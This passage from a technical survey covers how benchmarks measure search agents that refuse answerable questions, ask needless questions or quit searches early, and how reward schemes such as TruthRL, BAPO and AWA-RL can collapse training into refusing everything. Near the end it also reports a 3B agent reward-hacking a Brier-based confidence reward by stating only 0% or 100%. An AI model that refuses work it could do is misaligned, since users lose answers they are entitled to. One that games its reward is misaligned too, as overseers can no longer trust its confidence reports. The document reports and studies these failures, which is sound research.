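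Tests of other kinds of assistants measure unnecessary questions more carefully. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts how often a model keeps asking after the user has clarified everything, and how often it handles a clear task without asking. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks, flags repeated questions, questions about information already in the task, and sets of questions whose burden outweighs their benefit. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged whether to ask, so a high rate of asking doesn't by itself show good judgement.

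In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of the 609 questions agents asked were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, since agents asked far more often when users had told them to check before acting. Asking didn't reliably improve scores either. When the same model attempted the same task several times, the attempts with a question scored higher than those without one for four models and lower for five.

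## Refusing questions the agent could have answered

By the ability standard, a refusal is excessive only if the agent that refused would have answered the question correctly. This is hard to establish because "I don't know" looks the same whether the agent would have been right or wrong. Testers can check a wrong answer against the reference, but for a refusal they have to estimate what the agent would have answered.

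One way to identify these refusals is to ask the model the same question without retrieval. If it refused to name Kane Cornes's father after a failed search but names him correctly from memory, it could have answered, and the refusal was excessive. However, a single right answer may be a lucky guess. The method also covers only what the model already knows, and people mostly need search agents for what it doesn't know.

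Testers can also run the agent on each question many times and count the correct answers. This works for questions that need a search, but it takes many full trajectories per question and can hide over-refusal. Suppose an agent refuses a question nine times out of ten and answers correctly the tenth time. Its success rate is 10%, so testers put the question in the "should refuse" group and count the nine refusals as proper. An agent that always refused would show no over-refusals. Forbidding refusals during the repeated runs avoids this, but an agent that has to answer may search differently.

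The easiest way to measure over-refusal is to pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one, as in OverSearchQA, and count how often the agent refuses the answerable ones. But the agent may be unable to find the answer to a question labeled answerable. A weak model would get many of these questions wrong anyway, and the user loses nothing when it refuses them.

### When every document is irrelevant

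Zhou and colleagues used repeated sampling to study what happens when retrieval fails. Their questions were all single-hop, and the models in their main results had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They distinguish four states, depending on whether the model knows the answer from training and whether the documents contain it:

| | Documents contain the answer | Documents are irrelevant |
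|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
| Model doesn't know it | Answer from the documents | Refuse |

Refusal is correct in only one of the states. The states were created by mixing supporting documents with irrelevant ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning, as the results of a failed search often do.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B handled the questions it should have been able to answer. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 of them in this group.

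| Documents supplied | Refused | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 0% | 1% | 99% |

(The last column is what the two published rates leave over. A separate measure in the same paper suggests 58% and 19% for the first two rows, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

Ten irrelevant documents made both failures worse. By these figures, the model lost 97 right answers, while refusals rose by 54 and wrong answers by 43. The model would seem to have become too cautious if we counted only the refusals, or not cautious enough if we counted only the errors. Something similar may have happened in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment that removed the supporting documents, but that experiment didn't separate refusals from errors.

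A single supporting document undid the harm from irrelevant ones and restored calibration. Zhou and colleagues estimated confidence in several ways, including the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. On English questions, the Brier score for this measure, where lower is better, was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten supported the answer. On Chinese questions, the scores were 0.250, 0.261 and 0.078. Adding ten more irrelevant documents to the supporting one made almost no difference.

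Part of this improvement came from the questions becoming easy, since a model that is nearly always right and nearly always sure gets a good Brier score. But Qwen was right 86% of the time with one supporting document, and a model with that accuracy would score about 0.12 if its confidence never varied. The actual score of 0.078 is better, so agreement between samples helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

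### Teaching a model to refuse

Zhou and colleagues then compared two kinds of refusal training. In refusal-aware tuning, or R-tuning, developers replace the answers to questions a model gets wrong with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the result. In-context fine-tuning also puts documents in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant documents, and the target was "I don't know" when the model could not answer correctly on its own. Another mixed supporting and irrelevant documents, and the target was always the correct answer.

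| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant documents | Overall accuracy, ten irrelevant documents | Over-refusal, one supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% |
| In-context, mixed documents | 0% | 43.0% | 0% |

(Overall accuracy counts right answers and proper refusals together.)

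R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues think it taught the model to refuse according to its own knowledge without teaching it to resist distracting text. It may also have damaged that knowledge. When the model was given no documents, the share of "should answer" questions it got wrong rose from 21.7% to 33.6%. Overall accuracy still improved, because the model refused 72% of the questions and about half of them should have been refused.

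Training with irrelevant documents worked better, presumably because the model learned not to refuse questions it could already answer just because a page was useless. But it also learned to disregard useful pages. With one supporting document, this model refused 69 of the 300 questions, while the untrained model refused none and got 86% right. The over-refusal rate of 17.1% probably understates the problem, because Zhou and colleagues kept the labels from the test without documents. Under those labels, 43 of the 69 refusals count as proper, even though the answer was on the page.

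The model trained on mixed documents never refused anything, and with ten irrelevant documents it answered 57% of all questions wrongly.

### Checking memory before refusing

Since neither kind of training struck a good balance, Zhou and colleagues added a decision rule that uses two estimates of the model's uncertainty:

1. The model's uncertainty without documents shows whether it probably knows the answer from training.
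2. The change in uncertainty once it has the documents helps to show which of the four states it is in.
3. The system refuses only if neither memory nor the documents seem to supply the answer and the remaining uncertainty is above a cut-off. Otherwise it answers, with or without the documents.

They compared this with a simpler rule that refuses whenever uncertainty exceeds a single cut-off. All the documents in this test were irrelevant.

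| Training | Over-refusal, single cut-off | Over-refusal, two estimates | Overall accuracy, single cut-off | Overall accuracy, two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 28.2% | 43.7% | 52.3% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 46.2% | 17.6% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| In-context, supporting documents | 24.3% | 10.6% | 68.3% | 69.7% |

The single cut-off raised accuracy but caused many needless refusals. Using two estimates reduced over-refusal by more than half in every row and also raised accuracy. The model trained with irrelevant documents reached the highest accuracy, 72.9%, compared with 62.0% when it decided for itself whether to answer.

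The test suits the method, however, because falling back on memory is always the right choice when every document is useless. Multi-hop questions also don't fit neatly into the four states. An agent might know that Chad is Kane's brother, need a page to learn about his stepmother, and find nothing on her husband. It would be in a different state at each hop, and an uncertainty estimate for the whole question wouldn't show which hop was the problem.

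### Damaging a passage by degrees

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, avoid much of the doubt about whether a model could have answered. They started with 100 questions, each with a passage, that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. They then had language models damage the question or the passage in one of six ways:

- The wording becomes ambiguous.
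- The passage contradicts itself, for example by giving revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- A necessary fact is missing.
- The question assumes something that the passage contradicts.
- The passage has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
- The question asks for an opinion that facts can't settle, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

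Each kind of damage comes in three strengths. Light damage, which covers a third of the test, leaves the question answerable, so refusing counts as a false refusal. Medium and heavy damage make an answer unjustified, so answering counts as a missed refusal.

GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that wrongly answered less often tended to wrongly refuse more often. Muhamed and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but the correlation could also arise because the models differ in how cautious they are, as agents A, B and C did in the earlier example. It doesn't rule out reducing both errors through better judgement.

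Refusal accuracy on this test is stricter than a refusal rate because the model must also name the right kind of damage. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score on single passages, 73.0%, but got only 36.1% on a second set of questions with ten passages each, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 47.4%. Models often reported a missing fact when the problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 more tokens raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

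The boundary between light and medium damage is a matter of judgement. Muhamed and colleagues kept an item only if all four models checking it approved, and an expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage set. Faulty labels could explain a few of GPT-4o's false refusals, but not a rate above 60%. A bigger limitation for this report is that the models were given their passages and never had to decide whether to search again.

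### Scoring both halves of a pair

A test with only unanswerable questions, such as HopRefusalBench, can't detect over-refusal. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) includes another such test, which measures "rejection accuracy" on 227 questions for which the retrieved documents lack the necessary information. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, refused 42.7% of them, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6%. These models clearly answer too often, but a program that refused every question would score 100%.

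*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools such as email, files and booking systems. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the task where it should abstain, the document's own record gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives it as 2025.

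An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the task in one half and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *q* would pass both halves with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both halves right |
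|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The paired score rules out trivial strategies, but it doesn't show whether an agent errs toward acting or abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same score, but a user would find Gemini too willing to act and Claude more inclined to abstain. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that did better at abstaining than at acting.

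Agents failed the "act" half of a pair 19.4% of the time on average, but not all of these failures were false abstentions, because some agents tried the task and didn't complete the required action. About half the pairs ask only for a report or a check, and on these the agent fails the "act" half only if the judge decides that it abstained. Accuracy on the "act" half was 9.8 points lower for tasks that required changes than for these informational tasks, so accuracy on the informational tasks must have been roughly 85%, which implies a false-abstention rate of about 15%. On informational tasks where they should have abstained, agents failed to do so 38% of the time.

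Even 15% may be slightly too high. Three people checked 200 of the judge's decisions and found four mistakes, each time because the judge had labelled a response as an abstention when most of them had not.

### Search agents that give up early

None of these experiments tests how well an agent decides whether to keep searching, which is the most important decision in a multi-hop search. An agent with too little evidence to answer can still be wrong to refuse, because one more page would have supplied the missing evidence. There is little direct evidence on this decision, and much of it is descriptive.

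*Demystifying Deep Search* gives the clearest account, describing agents that gave up on the Cornes question without opening Chad's page. The paper calls this "learned helplessness" and says the agents couldn't distinguish facts the benchmark had hidden from facts they hadn't looked for yet, but it does not report how often this happened. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, describes a single case in which an agent had to find mutations in the gene RNLS linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent ran one reasonable search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped. It could have tried synonyms, or looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic studies and then checked for the gene.

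In WebDetective's counts, given earlier, Grok-4 refused 30 questions despite having sufficient knowledge, but it would not have answered all of them correctly. When it had sufficient knowledge and did answer, it was right 71% of the time, so perhaps 21 of the 30 refusals were excessive by the ability standard. The same calculation gives about 28 of 66 for Doubao-1.6-Flash. Both estimates are probably too high, since agents tend to refuse the questions they find hardest.

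These counts miss the agents that give up early. An agent that stops before opening Chad's page usually lacks the facts it needs, so WebDetective records its refusal as *good*, even though the page was one step away and the agent may have used only a few of its forty visits. Doubao-1.6-Flash refused 58 questions when it lacked the necessary facts, and the published scores don't show how many it could have answered by continuing. A tester could find out by making the agent resume each abandoned search and counting how often it then reached the right answer.

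HopRefusalBench indirectly measures how often newer models give up on a sound earlier hop, because Xie, Sun and colleagues count this as one kind of faulty refusal. Faulty refusals of all kinds made up only 0.2% to 4.2% of each model's attempts with search, so giving up on such a hop was rare, at least on that test.

Other agents stop searching early to answer rather than to refuse. In *AgentHop* (2026), which tests 19 models on finding papers through chains of scientific citations, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 tended to submit an answer as soon as they had found something suitable. On questions with more than one target paper, submitting too soon accounted for 34% to 44% of their failures. Several other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5, often kept reading after they had found every paper they needed. A short search therefore doesn't by itself indicate over-refusal, and making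 agents search longer would help some models but add unnecessary work for others.

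## Training agents to answer or to refuse

The usual outcome reward gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same 0, so a guess is never worse than a refusal. With this reward, GRPO, the usual training algorithm, discourages refusals whenever another attempt at the same question is right. For example, if an agent attempts a question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and two refusals, the right answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven attempts, including the refusals, get about −0.4. If none of the attempts is right, the model learns nothing from them, so training can only make refusals rarer.

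Liu and colleagues looked for this effect before they designed BAPO. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers had made from the same model with an outcome reward, and told both to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. Accuracy was 41.25% before training and 51.25% after it, while the refusal rate fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. There were only 80 questions, so the percentages convert to counts:

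| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

(Three refusals out of 80 would be 3.75%, so the published figure is probably a slip.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that training weakened the model's awareness of its limits, but the results are not as bad as that suggests. The trained agent refused 12 fewer questions, and it gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones. If each right answer earned one point, it would score lower than before only if each error lost more than two points. But it has almost stopped warning users about its failures, since it got 36 questions wrong and refused only three.

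### When refusals earn something

The obvious remedy is to rank refusals between right and wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Their models answered with the help of retrieved documents, on four sets of questions that included HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
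|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Refusals rank in between | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the new reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. Users are better off with the new reward if a wrong answer harms them more than about a quarter as much as a right answer helps them.

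The same reward failed in *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025), which used it as a baseline for a 3B model without a search tool. Within 25 training steps, the model refused every question on all three datasets. One difference is how the two teams checked answers. Gul and colleagues required an exact match with the reference, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. They note that Wei and colleagues also saw refusals take over when they checked answers that way.

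A simple calculation suggests that this shouldn't happen. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *r* for a refusal, then refusing has the higher expected reward only when *p*, the chance of answering correctly, is below *r*. The +1, 0, −1 scheme is equivalent to *r* = 0.5, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the effect of adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by a constant. A developer who finds 0.5 too high could choose 0.05, and the agent should then refuse only questions it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

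Zhang and colleagues, who developed AWA-RL, tested several values of *r* on search agents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either from scratch or after the imitation stage described earlier.

| Refusal reward | From scratch: right | From scratch: refused | After imitation: right | After imitation: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | not reported | not reported |
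| 0.2 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | not reported | not reported | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.8 | not reported | not reported | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Training an agent from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for refusing made it useless. The same training without that reward would have produced an agent that answered correctly about half the time.

Part of the explanation is that success is rare at first. To earn the full reward, an untrained agent has to break up the question, write useful queries, read the results correctly and answer in the required format, whereas it can refuse by writing one sentence. But this doesn't fully explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. The rest of the explanation is how GRPO compares attempts.

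Zhang and colleagues use groups of 16 attempts. In a group with 14 wrong answers and two refusals, the refusals earn the highest reward, and each gets an advantage of +2.6 after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. This division cancels out *r*, the reward for refusing, so a reward of 0.05 pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as a reward of 0.9 would. If one of the wrong answers were right instead, each refusal would get an advantage of −0.08 at *r* = 0.05. It would take about 34 groups of this second kind to offset the push towards refusing from one group of the first kind.

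*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the groups of attempts that models produced early in training, on questions they had to answer from memory. Among the mixed groups that contained a refusal, those with only wrong answers and refusals were the most common. As refusals spread, the agent makes fewer real attempts, finds fewer right answers to learn from, and produces more groups in which refusing earns the highest reward. Once every attempt is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and training can no longer correct the agent. Imitation helps because the agent starts with a higher success rate, so it finds right answers before refusals take over.

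Even a very generous reward for refusing doesn't always make an agent collapse into refusing everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scheme that rewards a refusal as much as a right answer, so an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every question. Yet Qwen3-8B, trained this way, refused 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, keeping the confident answers and dropping the doubtful ones is the smallest change that raises the reward. The threshold *r* therefore predicts neither result well, and the starting point of training seems to matter at least as much.

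### Adding questions without answers

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and include unanswerable questions in training, where refusing earns a reward of 1. Zhang and colleagues tested different proportions of these questions. When they trained an agent from scratch, raising the share of unanswerable questions from 10% to 30% increased refusals on the ordinary test questions from 6.0% to 52.2% and reduced accuracy from 48.3% to 30.5%. When the agent was first trained by imitation, a 30% share had almost no effect, and the agent refused 1.8% of the test questions with an accuracy of 55.7%.

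A likely reason for the second result is that the imitation examples contained no refusals. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled attempts, so it cannot reward refusals if the agent never refuses.

Including refusals in the imitation examples avoids this problem, but it gives developers little control over how often the agent refuses. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples, the agent refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, respectively. Liu and colleagues got a worse result when they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers and, where it had none, on its own refusals. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.5%, compared with 51.5% for the same model with an ordinary search prompt.

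### BAPO: paying for refusals only when every attempt fails

BAPO gives each refusal a reward of 0.5 only if no attempt in its group of eight earns any credit for correctness. Otherwise, refusals earn nothing. In a group with six wrong answers and two refusals, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.7. If one of the wrong answers were right instead, each refusal's advantage would be −0.4.

This makes the 0.5 reward much less generous than it sounds. A refusal earns it only if the other seven attempts all fail. If each attempt to answer has a chance *p* of success, a refusal earns 0.5 × (1 − *p*)⁷ on average, while an answer earns *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 15%. This calculation leaves out partial credit and GRPO's rescaling. BAPO therefore rewards refusing mainly on questions the agent nearly always gets wrong, and a lawyer with a 90% cut-off would want a far more cautious agent.

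The rule doesn't prevent collapse by itself, since early in training most groups contain no right answer. Liu and colleagues add two restraints:

1. Training has two stages. In the first, the bonus for refusals is off, and it comes on only if refusals fall below 5% of attempts, so that the agent doesn't forget how to refuse. When the score on a validation set has stopped rising for five steps, the second stage begins and the bonus stays on. If a group then has neither a right answer nor a refusal, the model makes up to two further rounds of attempts at the question.
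2. In the second stage, the bonus is off for any question on which the eight attempts produce four or more different answers.

The refusal rate of a 14B model fell from 20% to 5% in the first 60 training steps, while the agent was learning to search, and then rose above 25%.

The second restraint rests on the doubtful argument that varied answers show an agent is still exploring. Varied answers are also one of the best signs that a model doesn't know, which is why Zhou and colleagues used agreement between samples to measure confidence. An agent that names five different directors in eight attempts is a strong candidate for refusing.

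The ablations, in which the team removed one part at a time, suggest that the second restraint matters little. These are averages over four test sets for a 3B model:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Without the diversity rule | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Without the diversity rule and the two stages | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for every refusal | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

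Using two stages makes a clear difference, and so does withholding the bonus when some attempt succeeds, but smaller differences may be chance. In another test, the team left the bonus off in the first stage. The agent stopped refusing altogether, so the bonus had nothing to reward later, and the run amounted to ordinary training with some extra attempts. It reached 40.7%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary training. Since two such similar runs differed by more than four points, the 1.5 points that the diversity rule seems to add are weak evidence that it helps.

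On HotpotQA, BAPO gave the 7B model an accuracy of 58.0% and a precision of 66.6%, against 60.0% for both after ordinary training. Over the 200 questions, the BAPO model refused 26 times and gave four fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones than the ordinarily trained model. Part of the gain in precision is available without any training. The untrained model, when instructed to admit that it couldn't solve a question, had a precision of 62.1% and an accuracy of 52.5%. With BAPO, the agent still refuses but keeps nearly all of the accuracy that training brings.

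To test whether the refusals were justified, Liu and colleagues gave the refused questions to the agent they had trained with the ordinary reward, and counted a question as correct if any of five attempts succeeded. That agent failed on 74.7% of the questions for the 3B model and 76.7% for both the 7B and 14B models. A similar agent could therefore answer about a quarter of the refused questions at least once in five attempts. This fraction doesn't quite measure over-refusal, because one success in five is a lenient standard and the agent tested isn't the one that refused.

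Gao and colleagues used nearly the same rule for models that answer from memory. A refusal earns +1 if every attempt in the group fails and −1 if any succeeds. Their first stage uses the ordinary reward on part of the data, so groups containing only errors and refusals provide no training signal there. This keeps the model from quickly learning to refuse early in training. The rule reduced accuracy much more without search than with it. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 42.7% of the time and refused 40.6%, while ordinary training gave 56.3% and no refusals. The model would have answered a third of the refused questions correctly. The rule still did better than the +1, 0, −1 reward, under which the model was right 34.9% of the time and refused 53.6%.

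### AWA-RL: a reward that depends on the question

AWA-RL sets a separate refusal reward for each question. Zhang and colleagues first have an agent that doesn't refuse attempt every training question, and record its success rate *p*. The basic reward for refusing is then

*r* = 1 − *p*^*γ*

with *p* raised to at least 0.05. The exponent *γ*, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower value makes refusing less attractive:

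| Recorded success rate | Refusal reward, *γ* = 1 | Refusal reward, *γ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the agent's current chance of success is still *p*, its average reward for answering is *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is below the refusal reward, 1 − *p*^*γ*. The cut-off is 0.5 at *γ* = 1 and about 0.245 at *γ* = 0.2, since 0.245 to the power 0.2 is 0.755. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the refusal reward with *p*^*γ*, which is not the average reward for answering and would put the cut-off at only 0.03 for *γ* = 0.2.

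These cut-offs can't prevent collapse either, because in a group without a right answer any positive reward for refusing pushes the agent towards refusing. To protect against collapse, Zhang and colleagues correct the reward for each batch of training questions. They use the recorded success rates to calculate how often the agent should refuse (the average of 1 − *p*^*γ*) and compare this with how often it does. Suppose the expected share is 25% and the basic reward for refusing a particular question is 0.24. If the agent refused half of the batch, that reward falls to −0.17. Refusing then earns less than a wrong answer, so training pushes the agent away from refusing. If the agent refused only 10%, the reward rises to 0.70. The team smooths the correction over several steps and changes it in jumps, so that one unusual batch doesn't upset training.

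As a result, the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.245 apply only at the start of training. The reward for refusing then rises and falls as training continues, and *γ* mainly sets how often the agent should refuse overall.

Setting *γ* = 0.2 gave the best RA-F1, the team's combined score. In agents first trained by imitation, average accuracy over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue was 0.529, compared with 0.552 when there was no reward for refusing, but precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 44% to 28%. In agents trained from scratch, where a fixed reward had failed, the same setting gave an accuracy of 0.459 and a precision of 0.591.

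After imitation, AWA-RL has a modest advantage over a fixed reward. With a fixed reward of 0.2, the agent refused 23.9% of questions and was right on 48.8%. AWA-RL at *γ* = 0.25 refused about as often (22.5%) and was right on 50.9%. The gap nearly closes at higher levels of caution. The choice of 0.2 also depends on the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1 for each error, *γ* = 1 would score higher (0.30 against 0.25), as expected, because that penalty calls for a cut-off of 50%, which is where *γ* = 1 starts. A developer who knows how much an error harms the user should choose *γ* accordingly.

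AWA-RL also rewards the agent for citing the documents that its answer depends on, as judged by a larger model. The agent can learn from this reward even when its final answer is wrong, so some of the stability may come from the citation reward rather than the refusal reward. This does not bias the comparisons with *γ* = 0 if the citation reward was the same in every run.

### Rewarding honest confidence

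Training can also aim at the other option, in which the agent always answers and attaches a probability. Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that search raised a model's confidence in wrong answers, went on to train agents with rewards that depend on stated confidence *q*, as a number from 0 to 1. Their first reward subtracts a multiple of the Brier score:

reward = *Y* − *λ*(*q* − *Y*)²

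where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent is right with probability *p*, its average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, whatever the value of *λ*. So the reward favours honesty. The difficulty is what it does to accuracy. An honest agent earns *p* − *λp*(1 − *p*), which at *λ* = 1 is just *p*². Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% then adds only 0.03 to the reward instead of 0.10. On hard questions there is little to gain from trying.

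Xuan and colleagues point to a related problem. At *λ* = 1, a right answer with no confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with no confidence. Their margin-separated reward keeps the two apart:

- A right answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²).
- A wrong answer earns −*β*₂*q*².

Every right answer now earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. But this reward is honest only under a condition. The average reward is

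*p*[1 + *β*₁(2*q* − *q*²)] − (1 − *p*)*β*₂*q*²

Setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the confidence that pays best:

*q* = *β*₁*p* / (*β*₁*p* + *β*₂(1 − *p*))

This equals *p* for every *p* only when *β*₁ = *β*₂. An agent with a 50% chance of being right does best to state 67% if *β*₁ is twice *β*₂, and 33% if *β*₂ is twice *β*₁. With equal weights *β*, an agent that states its true chance of being right has an expected reward of *p* + *βp*², so raising that chance always increases its expected reward by at least as much as under the plain outcome reward.

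The table gives the results on HotpotQA. Lower is better for ECE, and higher is better for AUROC, the measure of ranking.

| Reward | 3B: accuracy | 3B: ECE | 3B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.699 | 0.599 | 54.8% | 0.424 | 0.551 |
| Brier, *λ* = 1 | 24.3% | 0.148 | 0.902 | 48.7% | 0.330 | 0.583 |
| Brier, *λ* = 1/3 | 28.5% | 0.329 | 0.651 | 52.8% | 0.368 | 0.600 |
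| Margin-separated | 29.2% | 0.286 | 0.688 | 56.8% | 0.326 | 0.641 |

The margin-separated reward improved both calibration and AUROC without reducing accuracy. The AUROC gain matters more, because recalibrating after training can reduce calibration error but can't improve the ranking. The paper's comparison with a simple recalibration used a fixed setting that barely changed the error. Calibration also improved on SimpleQA-verified, which wasn't used for training. The 7B agent's ECE there fell from 0.441 to 0.150.

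With live web search, accuracy again hardly changed. AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.823 for the 3B agent but fell from 0.825 to 0.765 for a 4B agent from a newer model family.

The 3B agent trained with *λ* = 1 has by far the best confidence scores in the table. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well without doing what its designers wanted. Its ECE and Brier score are identical on all three test sets, as happens when an agent states only 0% or 100%. Together with the AUROC, these scores are consistent with an agent that states 100% on about 39% of HotpotQA questions and is right on 62% of those. It would state 0% on the other 61% and almost never be right. An answer given with 0% confidence is effectively a refusal, so this is a milder form of the collapse that refusal rewards cause.

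The 3B agent with the margin-separated reward shows nearly the same pattern. Its ECE is 0.286 and its Brier score is 0.289, which suggests that it also mostly reports confidence of either 0% or 100%. If so, about half of its "100%" answers and about one in six of its "0%" answers were right. The agent puts more effort into questions when its confidence is low, but its confidence scores aren't calibrated well enough for users to set their own cut-off.

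### Training an agent when to search

An agent that knows the limits of its knowledge should answer directly when it can answer from memory and search when it can't. Gul and colleagues' method, MASH, trains agents to make this choice, with refusal as a by-product. A correct answer receives less reward the more searches the agent used beyond the fewest used by any correct attempt in the group. In one version for multi-hop questions, each extra search multiplies the reward by 0.8, so two extra searches leave 64% of it. In the strictest version, attempts that searched receive no reward if another attempt in the group was correct without searching. After training, the developer can remove the search tool and count any attempt to search as a refusal.

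With search, the strict version answered 53.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly, using an average of 1.1 searches per question. A model trained without a penalty for searching answered 56.3% correctly, using three searches per question. Without search, the MASH model answered about 29% of the questions and was right on 59.9% of those. It refused 91% of the questions that the original model always got wrong, but also 31% of those that the original model always got right. A model trained directly on pairs of answers and refusals refused 12% of the second group.

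MASH can collapse too. To prepare the model, Gul and colleagues first train it to imitate trajectories with a randomly chosen number of searches. About a third of these trajectories end in a wrong answer. Without this preparation, the strict version stopped searching on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer, the model was asking for help on every question within 50 training steps, even with the strictest penalty. As with refusals, training settled on whichever action reliably earned reward and was easy to discover.

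MASH trains a model to recognise when its memory is insufficient. This is of limited use for the hardest decision in a multi-hop search, which is whether to stop when the passages found are irrelevant. MASH gives no reward for refusing at that point. In Xuan and colleagues' comparison, it also did little to improve the calibration of stated confidence after a search. The 3B agent's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.656 with MASH and 0.699 with ordinary training.

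Two other methods focus on the individual search step. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often trained agents searched for something they could have answered without searching, and how often they made errors in steps without a search. For Search-R1, 27.7% of search steps were unnecessary, and 34% of steps without a search contained an error. For another agent, R1-Searcher, the figures were 20.2% and 63%. Both agents therefore searched too much in some steps and too little in others, so training them to search more or less overall would make one of these problems worse.

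Their remedy rewards a right answer only if the model was confident in its search queries, meaning that it gave every word or word fragment in them a probability of at least 0.4. On seven question sets, the average score of a 3B model rose from 0.309 to 0.344. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, and needless searches from 21.1% to 19.9%. The method failed when they trained a model from scratch, so they started from one that could already search.

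Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, score each step by how reliable the agent's next conclusion is:

1. They sample several conclusions from the model at that point and measure how probable the model finds its own words.
2. A curve, fitted beforehand to 50,000 cases, converts this into an expected accuracy.
3. A step without a search scores well if the expected accuracy is above a fixed reference.
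4. A search scores well if the expected accuracy is higher with the retrieved passages than without them.

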